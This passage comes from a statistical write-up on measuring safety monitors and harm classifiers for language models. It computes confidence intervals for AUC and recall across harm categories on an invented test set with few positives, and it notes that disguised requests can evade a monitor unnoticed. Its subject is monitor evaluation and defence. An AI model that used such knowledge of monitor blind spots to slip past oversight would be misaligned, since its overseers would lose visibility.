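$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)\;\to\;\frac{Q_2-A^2}{n}=\frac{A^2(1-A)}{(1+A)\,n}$$

The number of negatives has dropped out. At an AUC of 0.90, the standard errors are as follows.

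| Positives | As many negatives as positives | 1,000 negatives | Unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With five positives, going from five negatives to an unlimited supply lowers the standard error by only 15%. Going from five positives to 20 halves it.

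Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, split the variance into three parts: one from differences between positives, divided by $n$; one from differences between negatives, divided by $m$; and an interaction, divided by $nm$. Adding negatives does not reduce the part from differences between positives.

A simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* kept the test set at 1,000 examples while reducing the number of positives from 500 to 25. The average AUC stayed close to 0.76, but its reported standard error rose from 0.001 to 0.005. Each average covers 100 runs, so the standard error of a single run should be about ten times as large, or roughly 0.05 with 25 positives. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.057 for the same number of positives.

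The total size of a test set is therefore a poor guide to the precision of its estimates. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) tested a shortcut for calculating confidence intervals from just the AUC and the total number of examples. The 95% intervals had a median coverage of about 95% when the two groups were equal in size, but 76% when there were nine negatives for every positive. The biological category is even more imbalanced, with 200 negatives for every positive.

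### Standard errors for the eight categories

The next table applies the full formula, with 1,000 negatives, to the invented data set. One column uses each category's observed AUC. The other uses the pooled AUC of 0.916 for every category, so that only the number of positives differs between rows.

| Harm category | Positives | Observed AUC | Standard error at observed AUC | Standard error at 0.916 |
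|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 0.93 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 0.91 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Harassment | 45 | 0.88 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Weapons | 20 | 0.84 | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| Drugs | 12 | 0.97 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Trafficking | 8 | 0.79 | 0.096 | 0.068 |
| Biological | 5 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.086 |

The two columns are close for the four largest categories but disagree for the small ones. They disagree because the formula gives a smaller error for a higher AUC, and a small sample can easily produce a high AUC by luck. At its observed AUC, the drugs category looks almost as precise as harassment, which has nearly four times as many positives. Biological harm has a standard error of zero, even though it has only five positives. The column for an AUC of 0.916 avoids this problem but assumes that the monitor is about equally good at every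 category.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error depends almost entirely on the AUC and hardly at all on the shape of the score distributions. For AUCs of 0.80 or more, their exponential assumption gave slightly larger errors than the alternatives they tried, so it seemed a safe choice. But they drew up their sample-size tables for equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the finding does not carry over to a test set with ten positives and a vast number of negatives. The general variance formula gives these standard errors for five pairs of distributions, all with an AUC of 0.90:

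| Score distributions | 10 positives, 10 negatives | 10 positives, unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, positives half as spread out as negatives | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Exponential | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Normal, positives twice as spread out as negatives | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| Every positive above all negatives or below all of them | 0.095 | 0.095 |

When the two groups are the same size, the standard error is nearly the same in the first four rows, because a distribution that makes the positives' placement values vary less makes the negatives' values vary more. With unlimited negatives, only the spread of the positives' values affects the standard error, which ranges from 0.027 to 0.068 across those four rows.

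The last row is the worst case. Brunner and Konietschke cite a proof that the variance can never exceed $A(1-A)$ divided by the size of the smaller group, and they object to the exponential formula partly because it gives a variance below this maximum. The variance reaches this maximum when 90% of positives outrank every negative and 10% outrank none, so that the AUC is the proportion of positives that outrank every negative. A monitor that detected plainly worded requests but missed all coded ones would come close to this, and the exponential formula would understate its standard error by almost a third.

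The DeLong method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, but it estimates their spread from the same few positives. Suppose a tester draws five positives for the worst-case monitor, where the true standard error is 0.134. In 59% of samples, all five come from the 90% of positives at the top, so the AUC is 1.00 and the estimated standard error is zero. In another 33%, exactly one comes from the bottom, so the AUC is 0.80 and the estimated standard error is 0.20. Both estimates are badly wrong, and the more common one is too low, which makes the monitor look better tested than it is.

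Less extreme distributions cause the same problem, but less severely. In *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Cleves (2002) simulated normally distributed scores with 10 to 150 examples in each group, 5,000 times per setting. The DeLong, Hanley–McNeil and older Bamber methods all came close to the true standard error with 25 or more examples per group. With ten per group, all three tended to underestimate it when the positives and negatives were well separated, as they would be with a good monitor.

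Cleves's result is compatible with Brunner and Konietschke's algebra, which implies that the DeLong variance is never too low on average when there are no ties. Cleves averaged standard errors, which are square roots of variances. When a variance estimate varies from sample to sample, the average of its square roots is lower than the square root of its average.

Brunner and Konietschke recommend an estimator that removes the bias in the DeLong variance. In their simulations with ten examples per group, it was also at least as accurate as the alternatives. With many negatives, though, the bias is negligible. For ten positives, 1,000 negatives and an AUC of 0.90, it is less than 0.00001 without ties, while the variance is about 0.004 under the exponential assumption. The unbiased estimator is also zero whenever the observed AUC is 1.00, so a confidence interval for biological harm needs a method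 that doesn't rely on the spread of those five placement values.

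## Confidence intervals for the AUC of one category

Turning a standard error into a confidence interval requires assuming how estimates are distributed around the true AUC. For fraud, with 120 positives, the usual assumptions give nearly the same interval. For weapons, drugs and trafficking, the intervals differ noticeably, and for biological harm, most of the common methods fail. All intervals below are 95% intervals, and all methods assume that the positives are an independent random sample from the category.

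### The normal interval

The simplest method is the usual 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, with the standard error taken from the DeLong variance:

$$\hat A \pm 1.96\,\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}$$

This interval assumes that the estimated AUC follows a normal distribution centred on the true AUC, and that the standard error is about right. Kottas and colleagues note that the statistics package SAS prints this interval in its logistic regression procedure, so many published intervals are probably of this kind.

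The invented data set has no individual scores, so this example uses Hanley–McNeil standard errors instead of DeLong's. For weapons, 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.056 gives 0.73 to 0.95. For trafficking, 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.096 gives 0.60 to 0.98. For drugs, the interval is 0.90 to 1.04, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. SAS would cut the upper limit to 1, but the more serious problem is that the lower limit is too high. A monitor with a true AUC of 0.85 produces more variable estimates than one with a true AUC of 0.97, so it is more likely to produce an estimate as high as 0.97 than the formula implies.

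A common refinement replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, to allow for error in estimating the standard error. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) gives the formula for the degrees of freedom. When nearly all the variance comes from the positives, the degrees of freedom are close to the number of positives minus one. Trafficking then has seven degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.36, which widens its interval to 0.56–1.02. The lower limit is more believable, but the upper limit is now also impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1.

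### The logit scale

The usual remedy is to build the interval on a scale that has no ends. The logit of the AUC is $\ln\left(\hat A/(1-\hat A)\right)$, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Its slope at $\hat A$ is $1/(\hat A(1-\hat A))$, so the limits on the new scale are

$$\ln\frac{\hat A}{1-\hat A}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}}{\hat A(1-\hat A)}$$

and the function $e^x/(1+e^x)$ turns each limit $x$ back into an AUC. The assumption is now that the logit of the estimate is roughly normal.

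For weapons, the logit of 0.84 is 1.66 and its standard error is 0.056/0.134, or 0.41. The limits on the logit scale are 0.85 and 2.47, which convert to AUCs of 0.70 and 0.92. The interval for trafficking is 0.55 to 0.92. Both intervals lie between 0 and 1 and extend further below the estimate than above it. For drugs, the lower limit falls from 0.90 to 0.76.

Schüürhuis and colleagues get a similar effect in a different way. They estimate a ratio

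$$\hat q=\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat A)}{\hat A(1-\hat A)}$$

and assume that it stays the same for other possible values of the true AUC. The interval then contains every $A$ for which

$$(\hat A-A)^2\le 3.84\,\hat q\,A(1-A)$$

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Solving the quadratic gives the limits:

$$\frac{2\hat A+3.84\,\hat q\;\mp\;\sqrt{(3.84\,\hat q)^2+4(3.84\,\hat q)\hat A(1-\hat A)}}{2(1+3.84\,\hat q)}$$

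This is Wilson's interval for a proportion with $1/\hat q$ in place of the number of trials. For weapons, $\hat q$ is 0.023, so the 20 positives provide as much information as about 44 trials, and the interval is again 0.70 to 0.92.

The variance with $n$ positives is at most $A(1-A)/n$, so a tester who doesn't trust the estimated variance can replace $\hat q$ with its largest possible value, $1/n$. The 20 weapons positives then count as 20 tosses, and the wider interval runs from 0.63 to 0.94. Schüürhuis and colleagues describe this version as conservative for any score distribution, as long as the normal approximation holds.

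### The bootstraps

A bootstrap resamples the data instead of relying on a formula. The tester draws as many positives as there were originally, with replacement, does the same for the negatives, and recomputes the AUC. After a thousand or more repeats, the percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed AUCs. This method assumes that the recomputed AUCs vary around the original estimate in the same way that estimates from new data would vary around the true AUC.

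Suppose again that the monitor misses one of the eight trafficking requests completely, and that the other seven each have a placement value of 0.903. Resampling the 1,000 negatives makes little difference, so we can hold them fixed and compute the results exactly. A resample that contains the missed request $k$ times has an AUC of $0.903\,(8-k)/8$. The missed request is absent from about 34% of resamples and appears three or more times in about 7%. The percentile interval is 0.56 to 0.90.

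That upper limit shows a defect of the method. A resample's AUC can't be higher than the highest placement value in the original sample, so the interval stops at 0.90 even if the monitor misses only one in a hundred such requests.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses different percentiles of the same resamples:

$$\alpha_{1,2}=\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0\mp1.96}{1-a(z_0\mp1.96)}\right)$$

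Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The correction $z_0$ measures how far the middle of the resamples lies from the estimate: it is the normal quantile of the share of resamples that fall below it, with ties counted as half. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, and for the positives it comes straight from the placement values:

$$a=\frac{\sum(V_i-\hat A)^3}{6\left[\sum(V_i-\hat A)^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

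In the example, $z_0$ is −0.10 and $a$ is −0.13, so the method takes the 0.16th and 92nd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The interval becomes 0.45 to 0.90. The lower limit drops considerably, but the upper limit has little room to move.

Small samples also have few distinct resamples. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, counts 126 for five positives, 462 for six and 6,435 for eight. With five positives, drawing more than a few hundred resamples mostly repeats earlier ones.

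Tasche tested the consequences on simulated credit scores, with defaulting borrowers as the rare class. Each data set had 250 solvent borrowers and between 5 and 50 who defaulted, and the true AUC was about 0.72. For each number of defaults, Tasche simulated 100 data sets and drew 999 resamples from each. The bootstrap intervals were the "basic" kind, which mirror the percentile interval around the estimate. For example, if the percentile limits lie 0.23 below the estimate and 0.11 above it, the basic limits lie 0.11 below and 0.23 above. The table shows how many of the 100 intervals contained the true AUC, for continuous scores and for scores grouped into 17 credit grades.

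| Defaults | Normal, continuous | Bootstrap, continuous | Normal, 17 grades | Bootstrap, 17 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 82 | 81 | 74 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 91 | 88 |
| 15 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 87 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 |

With 100 runs, each of these figures has a standard error of two to four points, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable, but the results at five defaults are clearly poor. In one of the runs with 17 grades, the AUC estimated from five defaults was 0.952, with a normal interval of 0.90 to 1.00, when the true value was 0.714. The bootstrap interval on the same data was slightly worse, at 0.91 to 1.00.

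This result is limited evidence about monitors, because Tasche didn't test percentile or BCa bootstrap intervals and an AUC of 0.72 is a fairly easy case. Intervals become less reliable as the true AUC approaches 1.

### Intervals that test every possible value

Another family of methods calculates, for each possible true AUC, the probability that a monitor with that AUC would do at least as well as the one observed. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the AUC at which this probability is 2.5%. The upper limit is the AUC at which the probability of doing no better than the observed monitor is 2.5%. These methods don't need a standard error, but they need a model of the scores, because the AUC alone doesn't determine these probabilities. *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic* (Newcombe, 2005) develops tail-area intervals of this kind for very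 small samples and extreme results.

In the second part of the same work, Newcombe compared several approximate methods and recommended a modified Hanley–McNeil interval for continuous scores. It contains every $A$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error computed at $A$ instead of at $\hat A$. The variance is

$$V(A)=\frac{A(1-A)}{nm}\left[1+\frac{n+m-2}{2}\left(\frac{1-A}{2-A}+\frac{A}{1+A}\right)\right]$$

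The original formula multiplies the first fraction in the inner brackets by $n-1$ and the second by $m-1$. Newcombe's version multiplies both by the average of $n-1$ and $m-1$, which changes nothing when the groups are the same size. With ten positives, an unlimited supply of negatives and an AUC of 0.90, it lowers the estimated standard error from 0.065 to 0.050. That is close to the true value of 0.047 for normal scores with equal spread, but well below the true value of 0.068 when the positives' scores are twice as spread out as the negatives'. The positives may well have this wider spread in a category that mixes blatant and disguised requests.

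At $A=\tfrac12$, Newcombe's variance reduces to $(n+m+1)/(12nm)$, which is the variance used for scores without ties in the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, the standard rank test of whether two groups of scores have the same distribution. In *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, Fay and Malinovsky (2018) aimed to make the interval and the test agree in every case, so that a 95% interval excludes 0.5 if and only if the test rejects at the 5% level.

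Tasche's results show why someone might want that. With five defaults, the rank test detected no skill in 57 of the 100 data sets, but the normal interval contained 0.5 in only 47 and the bootstrap interval in only 38. A tester could therefore often have reported an interval entirely above chance even though the test detected no skill on the same data. With 15 or more defaults, the normal interval and the test agreed almost perfectly.

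Fay and Malinovsky's intervals assume proportional odds, meaning that some rescaling of the scores would turn both groups into logistic distributions of the same shape, one shifted relative to the other (R Documentation, *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test with Confidence Interval on Mann-Whitney Parameter*). The approximate version generalises Newcombe's interval by adjusting for ties and allowing a continuity correction. The exact version goes through every way of assigning the labels, which is practical only with fewer than ten examples in each group. There are over eight trillion ways to choose five positives from 1,005 examples, so a tester with many negatives has to use random relabellings or the approximate version.

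The next table compares the methods on the four small categories. The last column is the Wilson-type interval with the largest possible variance.

| Harm category | Positives | Normal | Logit | Wilson-type | Newcombe | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 | 0.73–0.95 | 0.70–0.92 | 0.70–0.92 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Drugs | 12 | 0.90–1.04 | 0.76–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
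| Trafficking | 8 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.56–0.92 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.45–0.95 |
| Biological | 5 | 1.00–1.00 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.81–1.00 | 0.57–1.00 |

For trafficking, the last interval includes 0.5, yet the rank test clearly rejects chance. The estimate is 2.8 standard errors above 0.5, and the p-value is about 0.005. These results are compatible because the test only rejects the hypothesis that trafficking requests and harmless ones have the same distribution of scores. The interval also allows for a monitor that ranks half of all trafficking requests above every harmless one and the other half below, which would have an AUC of 0.5 even though its scores are far from random.

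### Small totals and rare positives

Most simulations of these intervals use small groups of similar size, and the logit interval does well in them. Kottas and colleagues simulated each setting 10,000 times. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUC of 0.90, the normal interval covered the true value 89% of the time. With 40 examples in total, the logit interval's coverage was at or slightly above 95%. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, also ran 10,000 simulations per setting, with true AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The logit interval with the DeLong variance stayed close to 95% coverage even with only 63 examples in total.

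The number of positives matters more here than the total number of examples. Shu and Zou's smallest samples had only 63 examples, compared with the 1,005 behind the biological score. But they never had more than two negatives for each positive, so they contained at least 21 positives, four times as many as the biological category.

Kottas and colleagues tested nine negatives per positive and found that the logit interval's median coverage was slightly below 95%. Their smallest sample at that ratio had four positives and 36 negatives, but the median also includes samples with up to 20 positives and easier values of the AUC.

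More recently, Schüürhuis and colleagues simulated high AUCs in groups of 15 and 30, with normally distributed scores. When both groups had the same spread, the t-based interval's coverage dropped below 92.5% once the true AUC passed about 0.8. Their Wilson-type interval kept adequate coverage until about 0.85 with 15 in each group, and about 0.9 with groups of 30 and 15. For groups smaller than 15, they recommend a permutation interval, which shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the estimate's distance from 0.5 in standard errors, and uses the spread of those distances in place of 1.96. Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke proved that this approach remains valid in large samples when the true AUC is not 0.5, but in the simulations its coverage fell at about the same AUC as the t-based interval's. Many monitors have AUCs above 0.9, so the recommendation doesn't help much here.

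With few positives and unlimited negatives, we can calculate the exact coverage for the worst-case monitor from the previous section, which ranks 90% of positives above every negative and the rest below them all.

| Positives | Normal: coverage | Logit: samples with no interval | Logit: coverage in the rest | Largest variance: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 59% | 98% | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 98% | 93% |
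| 20 | 88% | 12% | 95% | 96% |

The normal interval fails whenever the sample contains no missed request, because it then has zero width. The logit interval produces an error in the same samples instead of a wrong interval, which is the only reason it looks much better.

That protection disappears if the monitor changes slightly, so that detected requests have placement values just below 1. Five detected requests with values of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.990 and 0.985 give an AUC of 0.993 and a logit interval of 0.986 to 0.997. The true AUC is still about 0.9, since the monitor still misses one request in ten. As before, 59% of samples of five contain no missed request, so the logit interval's coverage is only about 40%, and the tester gets no warning. The largest-variance interval for the same five positives is 0.56 to 1.00.

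The studies with normally distributed scores would not reveal this failure. In a normal distribution, the spread of scores in the sample gives some information about the scores of unseen requests. But if a category contains a separate kind of request that the monitor misses, and the sample includes none of that kind, a variance estimated from the sample cannot account for it.

### Perfect separation

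For the five biological positives, the DeLong variance is zero, so the normal interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1.00, so the percentile and basic intervals are the same. The BCa corrections are undefined. The logit method fails because the logit of 1 is infinite, and the permutation method fails because it divides by a standard error of zero.

Software can report a wrong interval when the AUC is 1. In *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, Marchenko (2009) replied to a user of the statistics package Stata who had 109 observations and an AUC of 1.0000. The program had printed a 95% interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006. Those are the exact limits for one success in 109 trials, so the program seems to have treated the AUC of 1 as a count of one.

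The methods that still return a usable interval all put the upper limit at 1, but their lower limits for biological harm range from 0.48 to 0.99.

| Method | Lower limit | What it assumes about the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 0.48 | Nothing |
| Largest variance | 0.57 | Nothing, but needs a normal approximation with five positives |
| Hanley–McNeil variance at each candidate AUC | 0.75 | Exponential distributions, normal approximation |
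| Newcombe | 0.81 | The averaged variance, normal approximation |
| Tail area, exponential | 0.91 | Exponential distributions |
| Tail area, normal | 0.98 | Normal distributions with equal spread |
| Tail area, proportional odds | 0.99 | Logistic distributions of the same shape, after rescaling |

The first limit follows from a short argument. Match each of the five positives with a different negative. The five comparisons share no examples, so they are independent, and the monitor wins each with a probability of at most $A$. Perfect separation requires winning all five, which has a probability of at most $A^5$. If the true AUC were below 0.478, this would be less than 2.5%. In general, the limit for $n$ positives is

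$$A_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/n}$$

provided there are at least as many negatives.

The second comes from Schüürhuis and colleagues, who propose using the largest possible variance whenever the groups separate completely. The lower limit then simplifies to $n/(n+3.84)$, where $n$ is the number of positives, which gives 5/8.84, or 0.566, for biological harm. This limit is slightly optimistic with so few positives. A worst-case monitor with a true AUC of 0.56 would separate five positives perfectly in 5.5% of samples, and the interval would exclude the true AUC each time.

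The three tail-area limits are so high because all five positives scored above the highest of 1,000 negatives. If the positives' scores follow a smooth curve, little of that curve can overlap the ordinary negatives. Having many negatives therefore helps in these models, but only because they assume a link between the top and bottom of the positives' distribution. If some biological requests are disguised and score like small talk, we can learn nothing about them from the five blatant ones, however many negatives those outrank.

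With five positives and an AUC of 1, the exact and approximate versions of a method can also disagree badly, because the normal approximation is too crude to reproduce the model behind it. Newcombe's variance is compatible with the rank test, but it gives a limit of 0.81, while computing the tail area directly under the proportional-odds model gives 0.99.

Basing the interval on the total number of examples would be a much worse mistake. Wilson's interval with the total as the number of trials did reasonably well when the groups were equal in size and the AUC was 0.90. For biological harm, however, the total is 1,005, and the interval would be 0.996 to 1.00. The largest-variance interval uses the same formula with 5 in place of 1,005.

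The rank test gives its strongest possible result on these data. Only one of the eight trillion possible labellings puts all five positives at the top, so there is no real doubt that the monitor responds to some biological requests. But it could still miss half of them, since a monitor that did so would get five out of five about 3% of the time.

### Which interval to use

The logit interval with the DeLong variance is a good default for categories with about 45 positives or more, as in the four largest. For fraud it gives 0.89 to 0.96, against 0.90 to 0.96 for the normal interval, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more for self-harm, where the AUC is higher and there are half as many positives. *AUC Based on the Mann-Whitney Statistic*, by Feng, Manevski and Pohar Perme, documents an R function that computes the logit interval as well as Newcombe's, the jackknife, and both the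 percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals.

With 20 to 45 positives, the logit interval is still the best-supported choice, since the simulations with balanced groups go down to about 20. For weapons it gives 0.70 to 0.92. The tester should also report the largest-variance limit, which is 0.63 for weapons, if the category probably contains kinds of request that the sample lacks, or if the observed AUC is above about 0.95, where the estimated variance is likely to be too small.

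With 10 to 19 positives, there is little evidence to support any variance estimate, so a report should give the largest-variance interval first. For drugs, this is 0.71 to 1.00. The report can also give the logit interval, 0.76 to 1.00, as the one that applies if the category's requests are all fairly alike. The bootstrap has no advantage at these counts, and in Tasche's simulations it did no better than the much simpler normal interval.

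With fewer than 10 positives, the largest-variance interval is the only one in the four-category table that doesn't depend on a guess about the scores or on a spread estimated from a few values. For trafficking, which has eight positives, it runs from 0.45 to 0.95. Listing the eight placement values next to the interval would take one line and be more informative, because readers could see whether the monitor ranks all eight requests moderately well or ranks seven very well and one very poorly.

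When a monitor separates positives from negatives perfectly, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the AUC is exactly $0.025^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of positives. This limit is 0.48 for five positives, 0.69 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. The interval for the biological score of 1.00, the highest in the data set, therefore still includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

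## Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The AUC averages a monitor's performance over all alarm thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Developers usually set it by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can tolerate more from a monitor that only sends conversations to a slower check than from one that blocks replies. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers against jailbreaks raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for their successor, which uses probes. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds at which at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations would raise an alarm. They counted whole conversations because one false alarm can interrupt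 an entire session.

After choosing a false-alarm rate, the developer needs to know the recall for each harm category at that rate, which the AUC predicts poorly.

### Equal AUCs, unequal recall

The invented data set has 1,000 negatives, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten of them score above the threshold. A positive raises an alarm if it scores higher than the other 990, which means its placement value is at least 0.99. Recall at this threshold is the share of positives whose placement value is at least 0.99, whereas the AUC is the mean of all the positives' placement values.

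The eight trafficking positives have placement values that add up to 6.32, which gives an AUC of 0.79. If all eight are at 0.79, the monitor catches none of them, but if six are at 1 and two are at 0.16, it catches six. Even a category with an AUC of 0.98 can have a recall of zero, if every positive has a placement value of 0.98.

The differences are less extreme with smooth score distributions, but still large. The next table shows the recall of three monitors with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.91, the AUC for cyber misuse.

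| Spread of the positives' scores | Recall at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the negatives | 0.1% | 5% | 67% |
| Equal to that of the negatives | 12% | 33% | 73% |
| Twice that of the negatives | 48% | 63% | 80% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10% the three monitors are fairly similar. At 1%, one catches 13 times as many harmful requests as another.

Bajwa and Poesio found differences of this kind in real probes. Their logistic-regression probe on the last token had nearly the same AUC for high-stakes situations (0.968) as for sycophancy (0.975), but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 68% for high-stakes situations and 86% for sycophancy. Another design, which scores activations along the line between the two classes' averages, had a higher AUC for high-stakes situations than for sycophancy (0.962 against 0.928) but lower recall (40% against 60%).

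### Partial and log-scale AUC

Recall at a single threshold can change a lot because of a few examples near that threshold, so some testers average recall over a range of low false-alarm rates.

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues stop at 10% and rescale the area $P$ so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{P-0.005}{0.1-0.005}\right)$$

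Here 0.005 is the area that guessing would give and 0.1 is the largest area possible. In their test of harmful cyber requests against harmless security requests, the probe had the highest AUC of the six monitors, at 0.962. The three text monitors had AUCs between 0.948 and 0.957, but their partial AUCs of 0.877 to 0.893 were higher than the probe's 0.867. Undoing the rescaling gives the average recall over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, which was about 75% for the probe and about 80% for the best text monitor.

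Even within that range, a partial AUC gives only a tenth of its weight to false-alarm rates below 1%, where a monitor that blocks replies would have to run. The log-scale AUC gives these rates more weight. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compute it over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They follow earlier work by Anthropic on monitors that need little compute. They chose the metric because the ordinary AUC can hide performance at low false-alarm rates, while recall at a single rate is often too noisy.

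The choice of metric made a big difference to their results. On two biological test sets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the monitored model, their probe had an average AUC of 0.98, and a probe of the kind that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini had 0.96. The average log-scale AUCs were 0.82 and 0.56, and those on the harder set were 0.68 and 0.20.

Like the AUC, the partial AUC and the log-scale AUC are averages over the positives, so with five positives each is an average of five numbers. In the partial AUC, a positive with placement value $V$ contributes $V-0.9$, or nothing if $V$ is below 0.9. In the log-scale AUC, a positive contributes 1 if it outranks 99.9% of negatives, ½ if it outranks 99%, and nothing if it outranks 90% or fewer.

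The log-scale AUC also needs many negatives. One of He and colleagues' sets of harmless chemistry questions has only 50, so its smallest possible false-alarm rate above zero is 2%. Below that rate, recall is the share of positives that score above the highest-scoring negative. Rates from 0.1% to 2% make up 65% of the range on the log scale, so 65% of the score on that set depends on one harmless question.

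### Intervals for a proportion

If the tester fixes the threshold before looking at the test positives, the number detected, $x$, out of $n$ independent positives from a category follows a binomial distribution. The observed recall, $\hat R=x/n$, has variance $R(1-R)/n$, where $R$ is the true recall. Given $R$ and $n$, this variance doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions, which makes recall easier to handle than the AUC.

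The textbook interval, named after Abraham Wald, is the normal interval for a proportion:

$$\hat R\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}$$

Wilson's interval computes the standard error at each candidate value of the true recall instead of at the observed one, and keeps the candidates within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. Its limits are

$$\frac{x+1.92}{n+3.84}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n+3.84}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+0.96}$$

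The interval's centre is the recall the tester would have measured with 3.84 more positives, half of them caught by the monitor. This moves the interval towards 0.5, especially when $n$ is small.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the recall at which the chance of detecting $x$ or more positives is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the recall at which the chance of detecting $x$ or fewer is 2.5%. Statistical software computes these limits as quantiles of beta distributions. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta($x$, $n-x+1$), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta($x+1$, $n-x$).

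If the monitor detects all $n$ positives, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$, the same as for a perfect AUC. This is 0.48 for 5 of 5 and 0.69 for 10 of 10.

Suppose that, at a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor detects 14 of 20 weapons positives, 11 of 12 drugs positives, 6 of 8 trafficking positives and all 5 biological positives.

| Harm category | Detected | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
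|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 14 of 20 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.46–0.88 |
| Drugs | 11 of 12 | 0.76–1.07 | 0.65–0.99 | 0.62–1.00 |
| Trafficking | 6 of 8 | 0.45–1.05 | 0.41–0.93 | 0.35–0.97 |
| Biological | 5 of 5 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.48–1.00 |

The Wald interval has the same faults here as the normal interval for the AUC. It extends above 1 for drugs and trafficking, and it has zero width for biological harm.

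### How often the intervals are right

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured the coverage of these intervals in simulations with true recall from 0.5 to 0.95 and 10 to 250 positives. The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap, which Anglin describes as the most common in practice, did worst. At a true recall of 0.95, both contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 positives, and with 10 positives the Wald interval contained it 40% of the time and the bootstrap 38%.

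Most of this failure comes from samples in which the monitor detects every positive. A monitor with a recall of 0.95 detects all of ten positives in 60% of samples, and the Wald and bootstrap intervals for those samples both run from 1.00 to 1.00, which excludes the true recall. Anglin found that when the bootstrap interval excluded the true value, its lower limit was usually too high. The errors therefore tend to make the monitor look better than it is.

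The alternatives did much better. The Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 positives and a true recall of 0.95. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was almost always at least 95%, as its construction implies. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two detected and two missed positives to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%. When 5 of 5 positives are detected, it gives 0.51 to 1.05, so the upper limit still has to be capped at 1.

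Anglin also fixed the bootstrap by adding two invented positives, one detected and one missed, before resampling. This brought coverage to an acceptable level at every sample size. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% when recall was high and positives were few. These figures are for independent examples, and coverage is much worse when many texts come from the same people.

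In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using normal-theory intervals on any small test set for language models, not only for recall. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 examples, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

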